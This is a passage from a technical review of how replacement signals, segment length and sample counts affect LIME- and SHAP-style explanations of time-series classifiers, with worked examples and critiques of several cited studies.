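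The network was trained on songs that mixed voices with instruments, whereas each planted segment contained only a voice. The researchers give this mismatch as a possible reason for the low success rates. Another possible reason is that the network estimates whether someone is singing at the middle of the excerpt and uses the rest as context, so a sung segment near the edge may hardly affect its output. An explanation that leaves out such a segment would count as incomplete in this test even if it were faithful.

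The researchers recommend that users of other models also list the replacements that make sense for their type of data, then pick the one whose explanations best match known answers. This procedure could hide a faulty model. If a detector reacts to loud instruments instead of the voice, as Mishra and colleagues suspected of their decision tree, the procedure would favour whichever replacement made the detector's explanations look most like singing. It is safer for a model that other evidence has already shown to use the right cue.

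Praher and colleagues got similar results whether they replaced segments with zeros, the minimum or the mean in their adversarial tests of another singing detector. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* found only small differences between zero and average backgrounds. Both results are consistent with the low overlap between explanations, because explanations can have similar average scores while highlighting different parts of each signal.

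### LIMESegment's background frequency

A constant value or random noise rarely looks like the rest of a signal. Sivill and Flach wanted a more realistic replacement, so LIMESegment builds one from the signal itself:

1. Convert the signal with a short-time Fourier transform.
2. Find a persistent frequency, one that is strong throughout the signal and varies little over time.
3. Discard the other frequencies and convert the result back into an ordinary signal.
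4. Copy the matching stretch of this background into the gap.

In a household's electricity log, for example, the persistent frequency might be the daily cycle. If the explainer removes a segment containing a spike from a kettle, the spike disappears but the daily cycle continues through the gap.

A replacement that keeps the persistent part of the signal works if the model doesn't use that part. But if a model estimates the size of a household from the height of its daily cycle, the replacement still contains the evidence it was meant to remove, so the output hardly changes and every segment scores close to zero.

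In an undergraduate project, *Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks for Pre-Symptomatic Pathogen Exposure Detection*, Richards (2023) applied the method to data from wearable devices, which the models used to predict whether a person had been exposed to COVID-19. The replacements looked more realistic for some types of measurement than for others.

| Measurement | Result of the replacement |
|---|---|
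| Stress score | Close to realistic |
| Heart rate | Plausible for a person at rest |
| Step count | The wearer appears to walk while asleep |
| Energy level | Jagged, although the original is smooth |
| Asleep or awake | A fluctuating signal, although the original has only two values |

Richards recommends a separate replacement for each type of data. For the last measurement, this could mean switching "asleep" to "awake" and vice versa. Richards also proposes testing how realistic a replacement is by training a classifier to tell original signals from signals with replaced segments. The worse the classifier does, the more realistic the replacement. This test would make it possible to compare replacements without relying on how a plot looks, but Richards did not carry it out.

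The explanations were poor. Every signal's explanation changed when Richards added a tiny amount of noise, and removing the top segment hardly lowered the models' confidence. The unrealistic replacements and the long segments may both have contributed, but the project did not test them separately.

### TSHAP's rule for choosing a background

Le Nguyen and Ifrim chose a replacement based on the model's output for it rather than its appearance. They started from the fact that Shapley values divide up the difference between the model's output for the signal and its output for the background, so the background sets the reference value for the scores.

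One proposal for a classifier with two classes is to use a probability of 0.5 as the reference, since it favours neither class, and to choose a background for which the model's average output is close to that value. For a model that predicts a number, the user picks a reference value r and looks for background signals that give an average output close to r.

An all-zero signal often breaks the rule that a replacement should not favor any class. ROCKET, a widely used time-series classifier, was trained on each of 49 two-class datasets and then given an all-zero signal. For 42 of the datasets, it assigned the signal to one of the classes with a probability above 0.95.

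They then tried five backgrounds on their hand-written classifier, which checks whether the frequencies of two sine-wave bursts add up to more than 60. The table gives the classifier's average confidence in the class it predicts for the background, and how similar TSHAP's scores are to the correct ones.

| Background | Model's confidence | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Average of the two class averages | 1.00 | 0.65 |
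| Average training series | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| All training series, one at a time | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Two bursts with a frequency of 30 each | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The two backgrounds closest to 0.5 did best. The average of the training series was not neutral, perhaps because waves of different frequencies partly cancel out and leave a signal unlike any real example. Using all the training series took about 6 seconds for the test set, compared with less than a tenth of a second for a single background.

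However, the test is partly circular. Le Nguyen and Ifrim defined a burst's correct score as its frequency minus 30, so a burst at frequency 20 has a correct score of −10, even though its frequency is higher than that of silence. Scores calculated against a background of two 30s were bound to match this definition better than scores calculated against zeros.

The role of the reference value is clearer in the experiments with a model that predicts the sum of the two frequencies. If the bursts have frequencies of 30 and 60, the model predicts 90.

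| Reference value | Frequency-30 burst | Frequency-60 burst | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 80 | −10 | 20 | 10 |

The slower burst counts towards a high prediction when the reference is 0 and against one when the reference is 80. TSHAP matched the correct scores almost equally well in both cases, with similarities of 0.92 and 0.94 respectively. All-zero signals, which worked badly as a background for the classifier, were the right background for a reference of 0.

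The rule can be hard to follow. On five real datasets, zeros and both kinds of average failed to meet the condition, so Le Nguyen and Ifrim used the training series. An output of 0.5 also does not prove that a background is neutral, because a signal with strong evidence for both classes may produce it, as may a signal so strange that the model's output means little.

### Changing a segment without removing it

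An explainer can also keep a segment and alter one of its properties. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Local Explanation Methods for Time Series Classification Models*, describe four such transformations. They object that LEFTIST's replacements are often meaningless. For example, random noise in a record of a country's electricity consumption does not correspond to any way of using electricity.

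| Transformation | Change to the signal | Property tested |
|---|---|---|
| Warp | Stretches or compresses a segment in time | Speed |
| Scale | Multiplies the segment's values by a constant | Height |
| Noise | Adds random variation to the values | Fine detail |
| Slice | Keeps one stretch and moves it to the start | Position and surroundings |

A high score for a segment then means that applying this transformation there tends to change the prediction. In GunPoint, the dataset of hand movements, the signals of one class rise faster than those of the other between time points 40 and 60, so warping that stretch could turn one class into the other. In a dataset of light measurements from two types of coffee, the curves have similar shapes but different heights in some places, so scaling is more informative.

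A segment's importance can depend on how it is transformed. Suppose a model detects a fall from the speed of a sudden movement and ignores its amplitude. Warping the movement in time would change the model's output, but scaling its amplitude would not. An explainer that replaced the movement with an average value would show that the movement matters, but not that its speed is the reason.

Transformations have practical drawbacks. Warping and slicing change the length of the signal, and many classifiers accept only one length. The user then has to add or discard values to restore the length, which alters the signal further. The effect of scaling depends on the unit. For example, increasing a temperature of 0 °C by a fifth leaves it at 0 °C, but the same temperature in Fahrenheit rises from 32 to 38.4 degrees. The user also has to choose how strong each transformation should be.

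### Five replacements on machine-health data

Solís-Martín and colleagues compared five replacements for removed segments: zeros, ones, the segment's own mean and two kinds of noise. They used LIME and SHAP to explain a network's predictions of how long a jet engine will run before it fails. The 256 inputs they explained came from NASA's simulated engine data, and each had 20 variables and 160 time steps. They had standardised the variables, so a zero was a variable's average and a one was one standard deviation above it.

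The table shows four of their measures. Higher scores are better. "Same input" measures whether repeated runs give the same explanation. "Similar inputs" measures whether similar signals get similar explanations. "Error after removal" reflects how much the prediction worsens when the test removes the highest-ranked values first. "Fall in rank" measures whether those values drop towards the bottom of a new explanation after the test alters them.

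| Explainer | Replacement | Same input | Similar inputs | Error after removal | Fall in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Zero | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| LIME | One | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| LIME | Segment mean | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| LIME | Normal noise | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| LIME | Uniform noise | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| SHAP | Zero | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
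| SHAP | One | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| SHAP | Segment mean | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| SHAP | Normal noise | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | Uniform noise | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Replacing removed segments with zeros gave the best results on all four measures with both explainers, though ones tied with zeros on the first measure. Zero is the variable's average in this data, so the result does not support using zeros where zero means something else.

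The tests may also have favoured zeros. Solís-Martín and colleagues give setting a value to zero as their example of removing it, and the "fall in rank" scores are consistent with the test using zeros throughout. Under the formula for the linear model, if the explanation was also made with zeros, a value the test has set to zero gets a score of zero and falls in the ranking. If the explanation was made with ones, that value still differs from the replacement, so it can stay near the top. LIME scored 0.75 with zeros and 0.07 with ones.

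Noise changes from run to run, so low scores for repeated runs are unsurprising. But the segment's own mean is not random and scored just as badly, so something other than the randomness of the replacement must have affected those runs. This makes the first column hard to interpret. The segment mean's low score for error after removal may be easier to explain, because some experiments used the change-point method to choose segments with little variation. Replacing such a segment with its own mean hardly changes it, which gives the explainer little information about what the network uses.

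### The out-of-distribution objection

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the model was trained on. Critics of LIME and SHAP argue that replacements create such inputs and so undermine the scores:

1. A signal with replaced segments is unlike the signals in the training data.
2. Training does little to control how a model responds to unfamiliar signals, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.
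3. The explainer calculates its scores from these outputs.
4. The scores may therefore describe how the model reacts to the replacement, and not how it uses the original signal.

*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) makes this argument about images, saying that a model's response to a grey patch shows only how the model reacts to grey patches. It also warns that attackers can exploit the difference between real and altered inputs to manipulate an explanation. For example, a model could detect LIME's altered copies and behave harmlessly on them.

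There is good evidence that many altered signals are unrealistic. In Richards's step counts, for example, people appear to walk while asleep. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) notes that adding noise can break the relationship between successive values. In its example, noise added to a yield curve, which shows interest rates for loans of different lengths, can produce a curve that could not have followed from the earlier data.

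The evidence that models respond misleadingly to such signals is more mixed. ROCKET's confident answers for all-zero signals show that it can happen, but most perturbed copies keep part of the original recording. Replacing less of the signal may reduce the problem, since Bolaños and colleagues got worse explanations when they made the surrogate match the model on a fully masked signal.

An odd response to the replacement does not always change the ranking of the segments. In the additive three-segment example from the first section, the correct scores were 0, 0.6 and 0.2. If replacing each segment also lowers the output by 0.03 because the replacement is unlike the model's training data, the scores become 0.03, 0.63 and 0.23. The irrelevant first segment now seems slightly important, but the order is the same. The order can change if the model reacts more strongly to the replacement in some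 places than in others, for instance where the replacement creates a sudden jump next to a loud passage.

#### Generated replacements

Ademi and colleagues propose to avoid unfamiliar inputs by using a generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. Their method, POMELO, does not blank out regions. It generates many realistic variations of the whole image, so that features which normally occur together also change together. It then measures how much each region changed:

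rᵢ = 1 − (change in region i) / (largest possible change in region i)

A region that changed by 30 per cent of the maximum gets a value of 0.7, whereas ordinary LIME would use only 0 or 1. POMELO fits a linear surrogate to these values.

The variations must be realistic and close to the original, yet different enough from one another to show what affects the output. These aims can conflict because a generator that stays very close to the original produces little variation. The method also needs the model's training data or similar data, which a user of a black-box model may not have.

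Ademi and colleagues report that the generated variations gave better explanations, closer to human intuition. That closeness is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model. They also found that scores for how well the explanations identified what the model uses were closely tied to the replacement method used to produce the explanations, as expected from the circularity problem. The experiments used images, so they do not show how well the approach works for signals, although Ademi and colleagues cite a related method for forecasts of blast-furnace temperatures.

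Realistic replacements can also hide what a model uses. Suppose an explainer removes one beat from a regular heart trace and a generator fills the gap with the most plausible content, another normal beat. The classifier's output stays the same and the removed beat scores zero, even if the classifier uses every beat. Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that POMELO explains the model and the data together. A low score may mean that the model does not use a segment, or that the rest of the signal makes the segment predictable.

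#### Different replacements, different questions

Defenders of simple replacements can answer that no single replacement is correct, because each one corresponds to a different, legitimate question. Le Nguyen and Ifrim put the general form of the question as "Why is o predicted instead of r?", where o is the model's output and r is the reference value. For a recording of a song, the questions could include:

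| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Silence | What if there had been no sound here? |
| Average level | What if this passage had been of ordinary loudness? |
| Accompaniment without the voice | What if the singer had paused? |
| The same passage, slower | What if the singer had sung more slowly? |

This reply accounts well for much of the disagreement between explanations. In the linear example, one set of scores compares the signal with a level of 0 and the other with a level of 4, so they do not contradict each other. The same is true of the scores for the reference values of 0 and 80. The reply may also explain part of the low overlap in the singing-detector experiment, where replacing segments with zeros compared them with an average sound and replacing them with the minimum compared them with near silence.

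A model's response to a replaced segment is not necessarily informative. A detector of faulty sensors will encounter flat stretches in normal use, so its response to a run of zeros is useful to know. An ECG classifier that has never seen a flat stretch may respond to one in a way that has no bearing on real patients. Replacing a segment with zeros is an equally well-defined test in both cases, but there is good reason to trust the result only for the fault detector.

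The reply also assumes that the user chose the question. Someone who runs an explainer with its default settings may want to know how the classifier's output would change if the singer paused, but get scores that compare each segment with the average sound of the training data. If the explanation does not specify the replacement signal, the user cannot notice the difference.

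## How segment length and number change the result

The length of the segments can change which moment ranks first, even if the model, the signal and the replacement all stay the same.

### A long event and a short cue

Suppose a signal has 120 samples. The model's output is 0.1, plus 0.5 if a 40-sample event is intact, plus 0.3 if a 10-sample cue is present. The event fills samples 41 to 80 and the cue fills samples 101 to 110. Replacing any part of the event lowers the output by the full 0.5.

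With 40-sample windows, the event fills the second window exactly and the cue lies inside the third. The event's window scores 0.5 and the cue's scores 0.3, so the event ranks first. With 20-sample windows, the event fills two windows. Neither half raises the output without the other, so they share the 0.5 and score 0.25 each. The cue still lies inside one window and scores 0.3, so it now ranks first.

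These scores are Shapley values. A linear surrogate gives the same scores if the explainer tries every on/off pattern and weights all patterns equally. With 10-sample windows, the methods give different scores. The table gives the score of each piece of the event.

| Window length | Pieces of the event | One window removed at a time | TSHAP | Shapley value | Linear surrogate | Cue, any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
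| 40 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.30 |

Removing one window at a time ranks the event first at every length, because removing any piece of it lowers the classifier's output by the full 0.5. The Shapley values are also correct, and they add up to 0.8 at every length. The highlight has moved even though the scores are no less accurate.

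A reader who looks only at the top window could still wrongly conclude that the cue matters more than the whole event. Adding the scores of neighbouring windows corrects this for Shapley values, because the pieces always total 0.5. It doesn't work for the linear surrogate with 10-sample windows, where the four pieces total only 0.25.

The example also assumes that the event lines up with the windows. If the 40-sample windows start 20 samples later, the event straddles two of them. Each then scores 0.25 and the cue ranks first, even though the window length hasn't changed. Moving the 20-sample windows by ten samples spreads the event over three of them, each with a Shapley value of about 0.17. If the model needs the whole cue, a boundary through the middle of the cue would split its score too. Changing the window length usually moves the boundaries as well, so comparing two lengths mixes the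 effects of length and alignment.

The event's score would also split if each of its samples added an equal share of the 0.5. But then removing half of the event would subtract only 0.25, so the cue's window really would be the most influential 20-sample window.

### Eight ways to place the boundaries

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the placement of boundaries matters in practice by comparing segments of equal length with seven methods that adapt to the signal.

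| Method | How it places the cuts |
|---|---|
| Equal length | At regular intervals |
| ClaSP | Where a classifier can easily tell the stretches on either side apart |
| Information gain | Where a cut most reduces the entropy (disorder) within segments |
| Greedy Gaussian | Where the data stop fitting one bell-shaped distribution |
| NNSegment | Where neighbouring windows have different closest matches |
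| Binary segmentation | At the biggest change, then at the biggest change within each part |
| Bottom-up | Wherever boundaries remain after merging many short segments |
| Kernel change-point detection | Where the average shifts, after an optional transformation of the data |

The five datasets covered hand movements (GunPoint), hand gestures, eye movements, the brightness of stars and a weightlifting exercise called the military press. The series had 150 to 4,767 time points and up to eight channels. The four classifiers were a neural network (ResNet), a random forest, and two specialised time-series methods, MiniRocket and QUANT. The explainer estimated Shapley values from random orders, with either zeros or the average training series as the background. The researchers scored the explanations with AUCD, which combines deletion and insertion, and with InterpretTime's two scores, AUCSE and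 F.

For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the scores hardly changed with the segmentation method, the background or the test's replacement values. Equal segments did as well as or better than most of the alternatives. They also take almost no computing time, so Papadeas and colleagues consider them the best choice in most cases.

They also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method that places them. No reported experiment tests this directly by varying only the number. They explain the small differences between methods by noting that, except on the star data, the other methods often produced segments very similar to the equal ones. If the boundaries barely moved, similar scores give little evidence about whether boundary position matters.

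#### The star data

On the star data, the binary segmentation, information gain and greedy Gaussian methods cut the series very unevenly. The researchers measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 for equal segments and lower for uneven ones. In its usual form, four segments of 25 points score 1, while segments of 85, 5, 5 and 5 points score about 0.42.

With ResNet as the classifier, these three methods had lower F scores than the others when the explainer used a background of zeros and the test replaced values with random noise. They had higher scores than the others when the test used the overall average instead, especially if the explainer also used an average background. Papadeas and colleagues suggest that a short segment's average can be far from the overall average, so replacing the segment with the overall average changes the signal a lot. Boundary placement did matter here,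 but the better placement depended on the test.

#### Where the scores disagree

Zero and average backgrounds usually performed about equally well. In three cases, the preferred background depended on the score or on the replacement values used in the test.

| Classifier and data | Better background by AUCD | Better background by InterpretTime |
|---|---|---|
| MiniRocket, GunPoint | Average | Zero |
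| MiniRocket, military press | Average | Zero with two types of replacement, average with two others |
| ResNet, stars | Little difference for most methods | Zero with one type of replacement, average with another, almost equal with two |

For the military press, the researchers chose the average background because it scored better on most of the measures. This support is weaker than it sounds because AUCD fills removed points with the average of an opposing class, which may resemble the average background more than it resembles zeros. The result could therefore partly reflect the circularity problem. AUCSE and F are not independent evidence either, because both are calculated from the same altered signals.

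In preliminary tests, a background made of several random training series did slightly better than either zeros or the average, but took much longer to compute.

### Dividing a segment's score by its length

SHAP gives each segment one score, but these tests rank individual time points. An explainer could simply copy the segment's score to all its points. Papadeas and colleagues recommend dividing it among them instead:

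φₜ = φ(S) / |S|

where φ(S) is the Shapley value of segment S, |S| is its length in time points and φₜ is the score of each point in it. They present this as a new technique for segment-based explanations, although WindowSHAP and TSHAP already divided window scores in the same way.

Suppose segment A has 100 points and a score of 0.4, and segment B has 10 points and a score of 0.2.

| Conversion | Each point in A | Each point in B | Sum over all points |
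|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the score | 0.4 | 0.2 | 42 |
| Divide by length | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

Division preserves the total of 0.6, while copying inflates it to 42. It also reverses the ranking, so that B's points come first.

Which ranking does better in a deletion test depends on the model. Suppose the test replaces the ten highest-ranked points. After copying, these all come from A. After division, they all come from B, and replacing them lowers the output by 0.2. If A's effect is spread evenly over its points, replacing ten of them lowers the output by only 0.04, so division does better. Copying does better if A is an event that the model detects only when it is intact, because replacing ten of its points then lowers the output by the full 0.4.

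In the experiments, division improved the AUCSE in the large majority of cases, most of all for ClaSP and the three methods that had cut the star data unevenly. The star and eye-movement datasets gained most. These results suggest that an even spread was often the better assumption for long segments, though AUCSE also favours explanations that find a few decisive points early.

Dividing scores by segment length gave practically no improvement for equal segments, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. Division therefore can't restore the event to first place in the event-and-cue example. With 40-sample windows, each sample in the event gets 0.0125 and each sample in the cue's window gets 0.0075. With 20-sample windows, the event's samples still get 0.0125, but those in the cue's window get 0.015 because fewer irrelevant samples share the cue's score.

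### More change points in LIMESegment

Skandali varied the number of segments directly by running LIMESegment with different numbers of change points. In two published examples, the highest-ranked segments at different settings did not overlap, even though the model and signal stayed the same within each example. One signal came from the Strawberry dataset and the other from a version of GunPoint with male and female actors as the classes.

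Skandali also measured faithfulness at four settings for each of five datasets. Each table cell gives the number of change points, then the score. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Fewest | Second | Third | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 3: 0.204 | 5: 0.072 | 7: 0.040 | 15: 0.001 |
| ECG200 (heart traces) | 2: 0.312 | 4: 0.191 | 8: 0.027 | 10: 0.016 |
| GunPoint, man or woman | 3: 0.025 | 6: 0.017 | 8: 0.010 | 10: 0.001 |
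| Chinatown | 2: 0.258 | 5: 0.305 | 7: 0.371 | 15: 0.004 |
| Strawberry | 5: 0.151 | 7: 0.251 | 10: 0.295 | 15: 0.233 |

On the Coffee data, the score falls from 0.204 with three change points to 0.001 with fifteen. The score measures the effect of reversing the top segment in time, so it tends to fall as segments get shorter, even if the explanation is just as good.

Reversing the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 changes its values by a total of 32, while reversing only the last two values changes them by a total of 2. The Coffee signals have 286 time points, so three change points give segments of about 72 points on average, and fifteen give segments of about 18. The Chinatown signals have only 24 time points, so fifteen change points give segments of 1.5 points on average, and reversing a one-point segment changes nothing.

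Segment length cannot explain every result. On Chinatown and Strawberry, the score rose at first as the segments became shorter. Shorter segments may have located the evidence better, or reversing them may have created unusual patterns that the model reacted to. The score counts any change in confidence, including a rise, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. Altering the same number of time points at every setting would have made the comparison fairer.

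The experiment is therefore good evidence that the highlighted moment can move, but it only weakly suggests that more change points make explanations less faithful. Random sampling may also contribute to the movement, because LIMESegment samples its perturbed copies at random and its top segment could change between runs with the same number of change points. Repeating each setting several times would have separated this variation from the effect of the segments.

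### Different window lengths in TSHAP

Le Nguyen and Ifrim set TSHAP's windows to 10 per cent of the signal's length and did not test other lengths. Skandali tested four lengths with a measure that compares two altered versions of each signal. One version sets the 10 per cent of points with the highest positive scores to zero, and the other sets the 10 per cent with the most negative scores to zero. These percentages stay the same whatever the window length, so the test avoids the main problem with reversing a segment.

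The table gives the results for the sliding-window version of TSHAP, with the best score for each dataset in bold.

| Dataset | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −0.024 | 0.269 | **0.339** | 0.225 |
| ECG200 | 0.121 | **0.153** | 0.114 | 0.094 |
| Chinatown | **0.179** | **0.179** | **0.179** | −0.018 |
| GunPoint, man or woman | **0.277** | 0.231 | 0.178 | 0.026 |
| Strawberry | 0.046 | 0.298 | 0.345 | **0.423** |

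No single window length was best on every dataset. On GunPoint, the score fell steadily as the windows grew, while on Strawberry it rose steadily. The three equal scores for Chinatown occurred because its signals are so short that the first three settings all used windows of two points, so they don't show that the score is stable across lengths.

Windows of 10 per cent averaged 0.231 across the five datasets and windows of 5 per cent averaged 0.226, well ahead of the other two lengths. The 10 per cent setting is therefore a reasonable starting point, but on the GunPoint data it scored about a third below the best score.

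The best window length also depended on the version of TSHAP. TSHAP ROI, which merges influential windows into regions, did best with windows of 20 per cent on Coffee and 1 per cent on ECG200. On GunPoint, all four TSHAP ROI scores were negative, while the sliding-window version scored up to 0.277.

The stride may have contributed to these differences. At the usual stride of five points, two-point windows cover only two of every five points, and TSHAP interpolates between them. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because TSHAP doesn't draw random on/off patterns, so with a fixed background its scores don't change from run to run.

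#### Other evidence on length

Huang and colleagues varied the length and number of ShapeX's learned shapes on their heart traces. With more shapes, ShapeX found more of the marked heartbeat spikes, but a smaller share of what it highlighted was correct. An intermediate length worked best for finding the spikes, though the classifier may not have relied on those spikes.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* varied the minimum segment length, and the deletion score changed by less than a tenth over the lengths tried, which is evidence against strong sensitivity to segment length. But a minimum length affects the result only when the change-point search would otherwise have made a shorter segment, so this test is milder than changing the length of every window. It also used only one of the paper's datasets, with settings separate from those of the main comparison.

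### What more segments cost

Shorter segments can locate evidence more precisely, but d segments have 2ᵈ on/off patterns.

| Segments | Possible patterns |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 24 | about 17 million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 77 | about 1.5 × 10²³ |

An explainer doesn't need to try every pattern to estimate a surrogate's weights. Suppose each copy keeps every segment with probability 1/2, all copies count equally, and there are many more copies than segments. The typical sampling error of a weight is then about

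2σ / √N

where N is the number of copies and σ is the standard deviation of the part of the output that the linear surrogate cannot reproduce. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

In the event-and-cue example with 20-sample windows, σ is 0.125. The cue's weight is 0.30 and each half of the event has a weight of 0.25, a gap of 0.05. With 100 copies, the typical error of each weight is 0.025, and one of the halves would outrank the cue in roughly one run in seven. With 1,000 copies, the error is about 0.008, and a half would almost never outrank the cue. Finer segments often have smaller weights with smaller gaps, so the same error can change their ranking more.

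In *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra*, Ortiz and Boquien (2025) faced this trade-off with galaxy spectra, another kind of one-dimensional signal. They used LIME to explain why a model flagged certain galaxies as unusual. Each input spectrum gives a galaxy's brightness at 3,773 wavelengths. They tried dividing it into 11, 111 and 943 equal segments, and also into segments that followed the shape of the spectrum.

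Ortiz and Boquien found that with very few segments, the weights covered broad regions and didn't isolate specific features. With more than 900, the explanation became noisy. They got a clearer result from 54 segments that followed the spectrum's shape. They judged clarity by inspecting the explanations of one spectrum and comparing them with what they considered unusual about it, so the result is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness.

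They then kept 77 equal segments and changed the number of perturbed copies. With 100 copies, the weights were noisy and unreliable. A structure began to appear with 1,000 copies, and the explanation was stable with 5,000.

When Ortiz and Boquien varied the number of segments, they also changed the number of copies per weight, because they kept their default of 5,000 copies. This gives about 65 copies per weight for 77 segments but only about five for 943. Each of the 943 segments also covered just four wavelengths, so its effect was probably small compared with the sampling error. More copies might have removed much of the noise. To test whether such short segments are themselves unsuitable, they would have had to increase the number of copies along with the number of segments.

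### How many perturbed copies are enough?

In 2017, Mishra and colleagues suggested that about 1,000 copies were a good compromise when using SoundLIME to explain singing detectors, but in 2020, *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* recommended 50,000 or more.

Both studies explained each excerpt five times and counted how many different components appeared in the top three across the five runs. A count of 3 means every run picked the same three components. If one run picks blocks 1, 2 and 3 and another picks 2, 5 and 6, the count for those two runs is 5.

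| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 24 time-frequency blocks | 10 time segments |
| Possible patterns | about 17 million | 1,024 |
| Excerpts | batches of 80 | 400 from one collection, 500 from another |
| Most copies tried | 10,000 | 70,000 |
| Suggested number of copies | about 1,000 | at least 50,000 |
| Average count if all picks were random | 11.7 | 8.3 |

The figures measure different things. The 2017 suggestion balanced stability against computing time, which rose to about five minutes per explanation at 10,000 copies. Explanations kept getting more stable beyond 1,000 copies, and the 2020 paper describes the earlier results as stable from 5,000. The 2020 figure marks where the typical count had fallen to 4. At that count the explanations still don't agree perfectly, but the disagreement can be as small as two components alternating in third place.

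The studies also used separately trained networks and different excerpts. The contrast therefore doesn't show that ten segments need more copies than 24 blocks.

The 2020 result casts some doubt on the earlier explanations of the decision tree and the random forest, which used only 1,000 copies for ten segments. Some of their top three segments might have changed in a second run. The 2020 study explained a network, not these classifiers, so only repeated runs could show whether their top segments would change.

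Random sampling is unnecessary with ten segments, which have only 1,024 possible patterns. In 50,000 random copies, each pattern appears about 49 times on average, so almost every model run repeats an earlier one. The explanations can still vary because some patterns are drawn more often than others by chance, which gives them more influence on the surrogate. Running every pattern once with fixed weights would remove this variation if the model and the replacement signal are deterministic.

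This would also be faster, since 1,024 runs would take about half a minute at the speed reported in 2017. Trying every pattern for 24 blocks would take almost six days, so random sampling is still necessary there. Enumeration removes only the variation caused by random sampling, and a different set of ten segments could still produce a different explanation.

A study of segment length should therefore measure how much the explanations vary between runs before it attributes a change to the segments. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) did this for tabular data, using a test that replaced exact ages with age ranges. It compared the resulting change in the score for age with the change from rerunning the explainer on the original data. For Kernel SHAP, the ranges changed the score more than a rerun did in all six conditions. For LIME, this was true in only two, both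 with ages grouped into just three ranges. In the other four, a researcher without the repeated runs could have mistaken LIME's ordinary variation for an effect of the grouping.
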